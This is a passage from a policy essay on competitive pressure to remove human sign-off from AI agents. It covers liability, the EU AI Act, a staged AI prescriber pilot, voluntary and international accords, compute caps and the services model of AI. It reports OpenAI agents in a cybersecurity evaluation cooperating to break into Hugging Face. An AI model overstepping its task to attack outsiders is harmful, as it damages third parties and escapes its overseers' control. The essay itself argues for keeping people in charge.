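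The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If the state wins, other developers will have to count damage to outsiders among their own costs, but the effect will depend on the amount. A 10% chance of having to pay $1 billion, for example, is an expected cost of $100 million. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A lead over competitors that raised that valuation by 1% would be worth $14 billion, or 140 times the expected penalty. A court order restricting how OpenAI ran its agents could therefore influence the company more than a fine.

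Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster caused a loss of 100 times a developer's assets, the developer would pay at most a hundredth of the loss. Insurance would have to cover the rest, or rules that apply before an accident would have to reduce the risk.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it. For most uses, the law doesn't require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

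The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts military systems and AI developed only for scientific research, two of the fields where developers have the most to gain by dropping human sign-off.

Utah is loosening human review of an AI prescriber as evidence accumulates. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Because the state sets the stages, the company can't reduce review early to win customers.

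If the doctors find no serious mistakes among 500 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.6%. That is low enough for a skin cream, because irritation does limited harm and the patient can stop using it. To be equally confident that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would need about 30,000 decisions without one. If even a single disaster is unacceptable, they can't measure the rate by waiting for one to happen.

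### Proposals to hold the line

Voluntary limits are the easiest to agree on. Kahn reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Three weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that promises four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

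Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face proposed a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They rank systems by how much control people give up, from programs whose output doesn't affect what happens next to agents that write and run their own code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step, and that developers should stop before the last one. This would allow many useful agents while still letting a person intervene.

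A ban on the highest level of autonomy would be hard to enforce, because a user can approve one command that starts hours of unsupervised work. The level of autonomy is also an imperfect guide to danger, since an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer may do less harm than a simpler one with access to a hospital's records. Even with the top level banned, a laboratory would still gain an advantage by going one level of autonomy higher than its rivals.

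Anthony Aguirre wants governments to change developers' incentives. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad abilities and great intelligence. He would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run the largest systems, and make developers of systems that combine all three liable for harm even without proof of negligence. In the game, the cap limits *g* and the liability raises *d*.

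A fixed cap on computing power weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a developer could build the same system after three years with a twenty-seventh of the original amount. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap. But a cap low enough to stop an agent might also stop a useful tool, since both can run on the same model.

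Developers could also reduce the reward for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. If the company that gained 40 points by dropping sign-off had to give half of them back to its rival, *g* would fall to 20 and the temptation would disappear. But it is hard to make a company keep such a promise once it is powerful enough to ignore it.

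International rules would have to bind rivals in different countries. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

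*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could favour a moratorium, contrary to critics of such plans who say that no country will give up an advantage. In its model, a country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, and racing reduces safety from 1 to 0.85. Two evenly matched countries that both pause can each expect 1 − *W*/2. If a safety of 0.85 means an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would leave the country with nothing, a country that raced alone could expect at most 0.85, even if it were certain to win. Pausing is therefore better whenever *W* is below 0.3, which means that coming second safely is worth more than 70% as much as winning safely.

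A government that believes the loser will be conquered would put *W* close to 1 and race. Each country also needs a way to check that the other has paused. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but the requirement that a person approve an agent's actions is a software setting that someone can change after the inspectors leave.

### Competing without open-ended agents

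Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether developers need open-ended agents to stay competitive. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers its result. To build a bridge, for example, people could use one service to survey the river, another to propose designs and a third to test them against simulated floods. Drexler argues that AI research can work the same way, with separate services that propose, train and test new systems, so a developer could improve its technology as fast as its rivals without building anything that pursues its own long-term aims.

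Some of these services would still be agents as defined here, because they act within their limits without approval of each step. Drexler's proposal gives up much of the human approval but keeps people in charge of what each service is for. That makes it much easier to maintain under competition than a rule that people must approve everything. OpenAI's uneven results give the proposal some support, since a laboratory whose agents are good at watching training runs and bad at other work has a reason to give them specific jobs.

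But a person or a program has to connect the services. If a person reads every result and decides which service to use next, the delay from human review returns, and by Amdahl's law it takes up a larger share of the total time as the services get faster. If a program does it, the whole collection may behave like an agent even if no single service does. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that limits on each task may not limit what many systems do together. Each of those agents was in a cybersecurity evaluation and had no open-ended task such as running a business or a country, but hundreds of them cooperated to attack another company.

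### Whether people should stay in charge

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and the company said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

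Altman's position is popular but doesn't specify how much a person has to decide. OpenAI's researchers are in charge in the sense that they choose which tasks to give their agents, even when an agent then works alone for hours. A company could leave people with fewer and larger decisions every year without ever announcing that they were no longer in charge.

Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he thought should remain subject to democratic processes, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for one car but less clear for a benefits office that lets an AI decide every application. Each decision is a task, but together the decisions determine who gets help, and officials may have to study thousands of cases to find out what the policy has become.

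People often make a better system's answers worse by overruling them. That is a good reason to stop reviewing decisions whose results people can measure and correct, but it doesn't justify giving up control that people could not later take back. Even if most companies handed over control, that wouldn't be good evidence for doing so. In the game with *g* at 40, both developers drop human sign-off, although both would have been better off if neither had.
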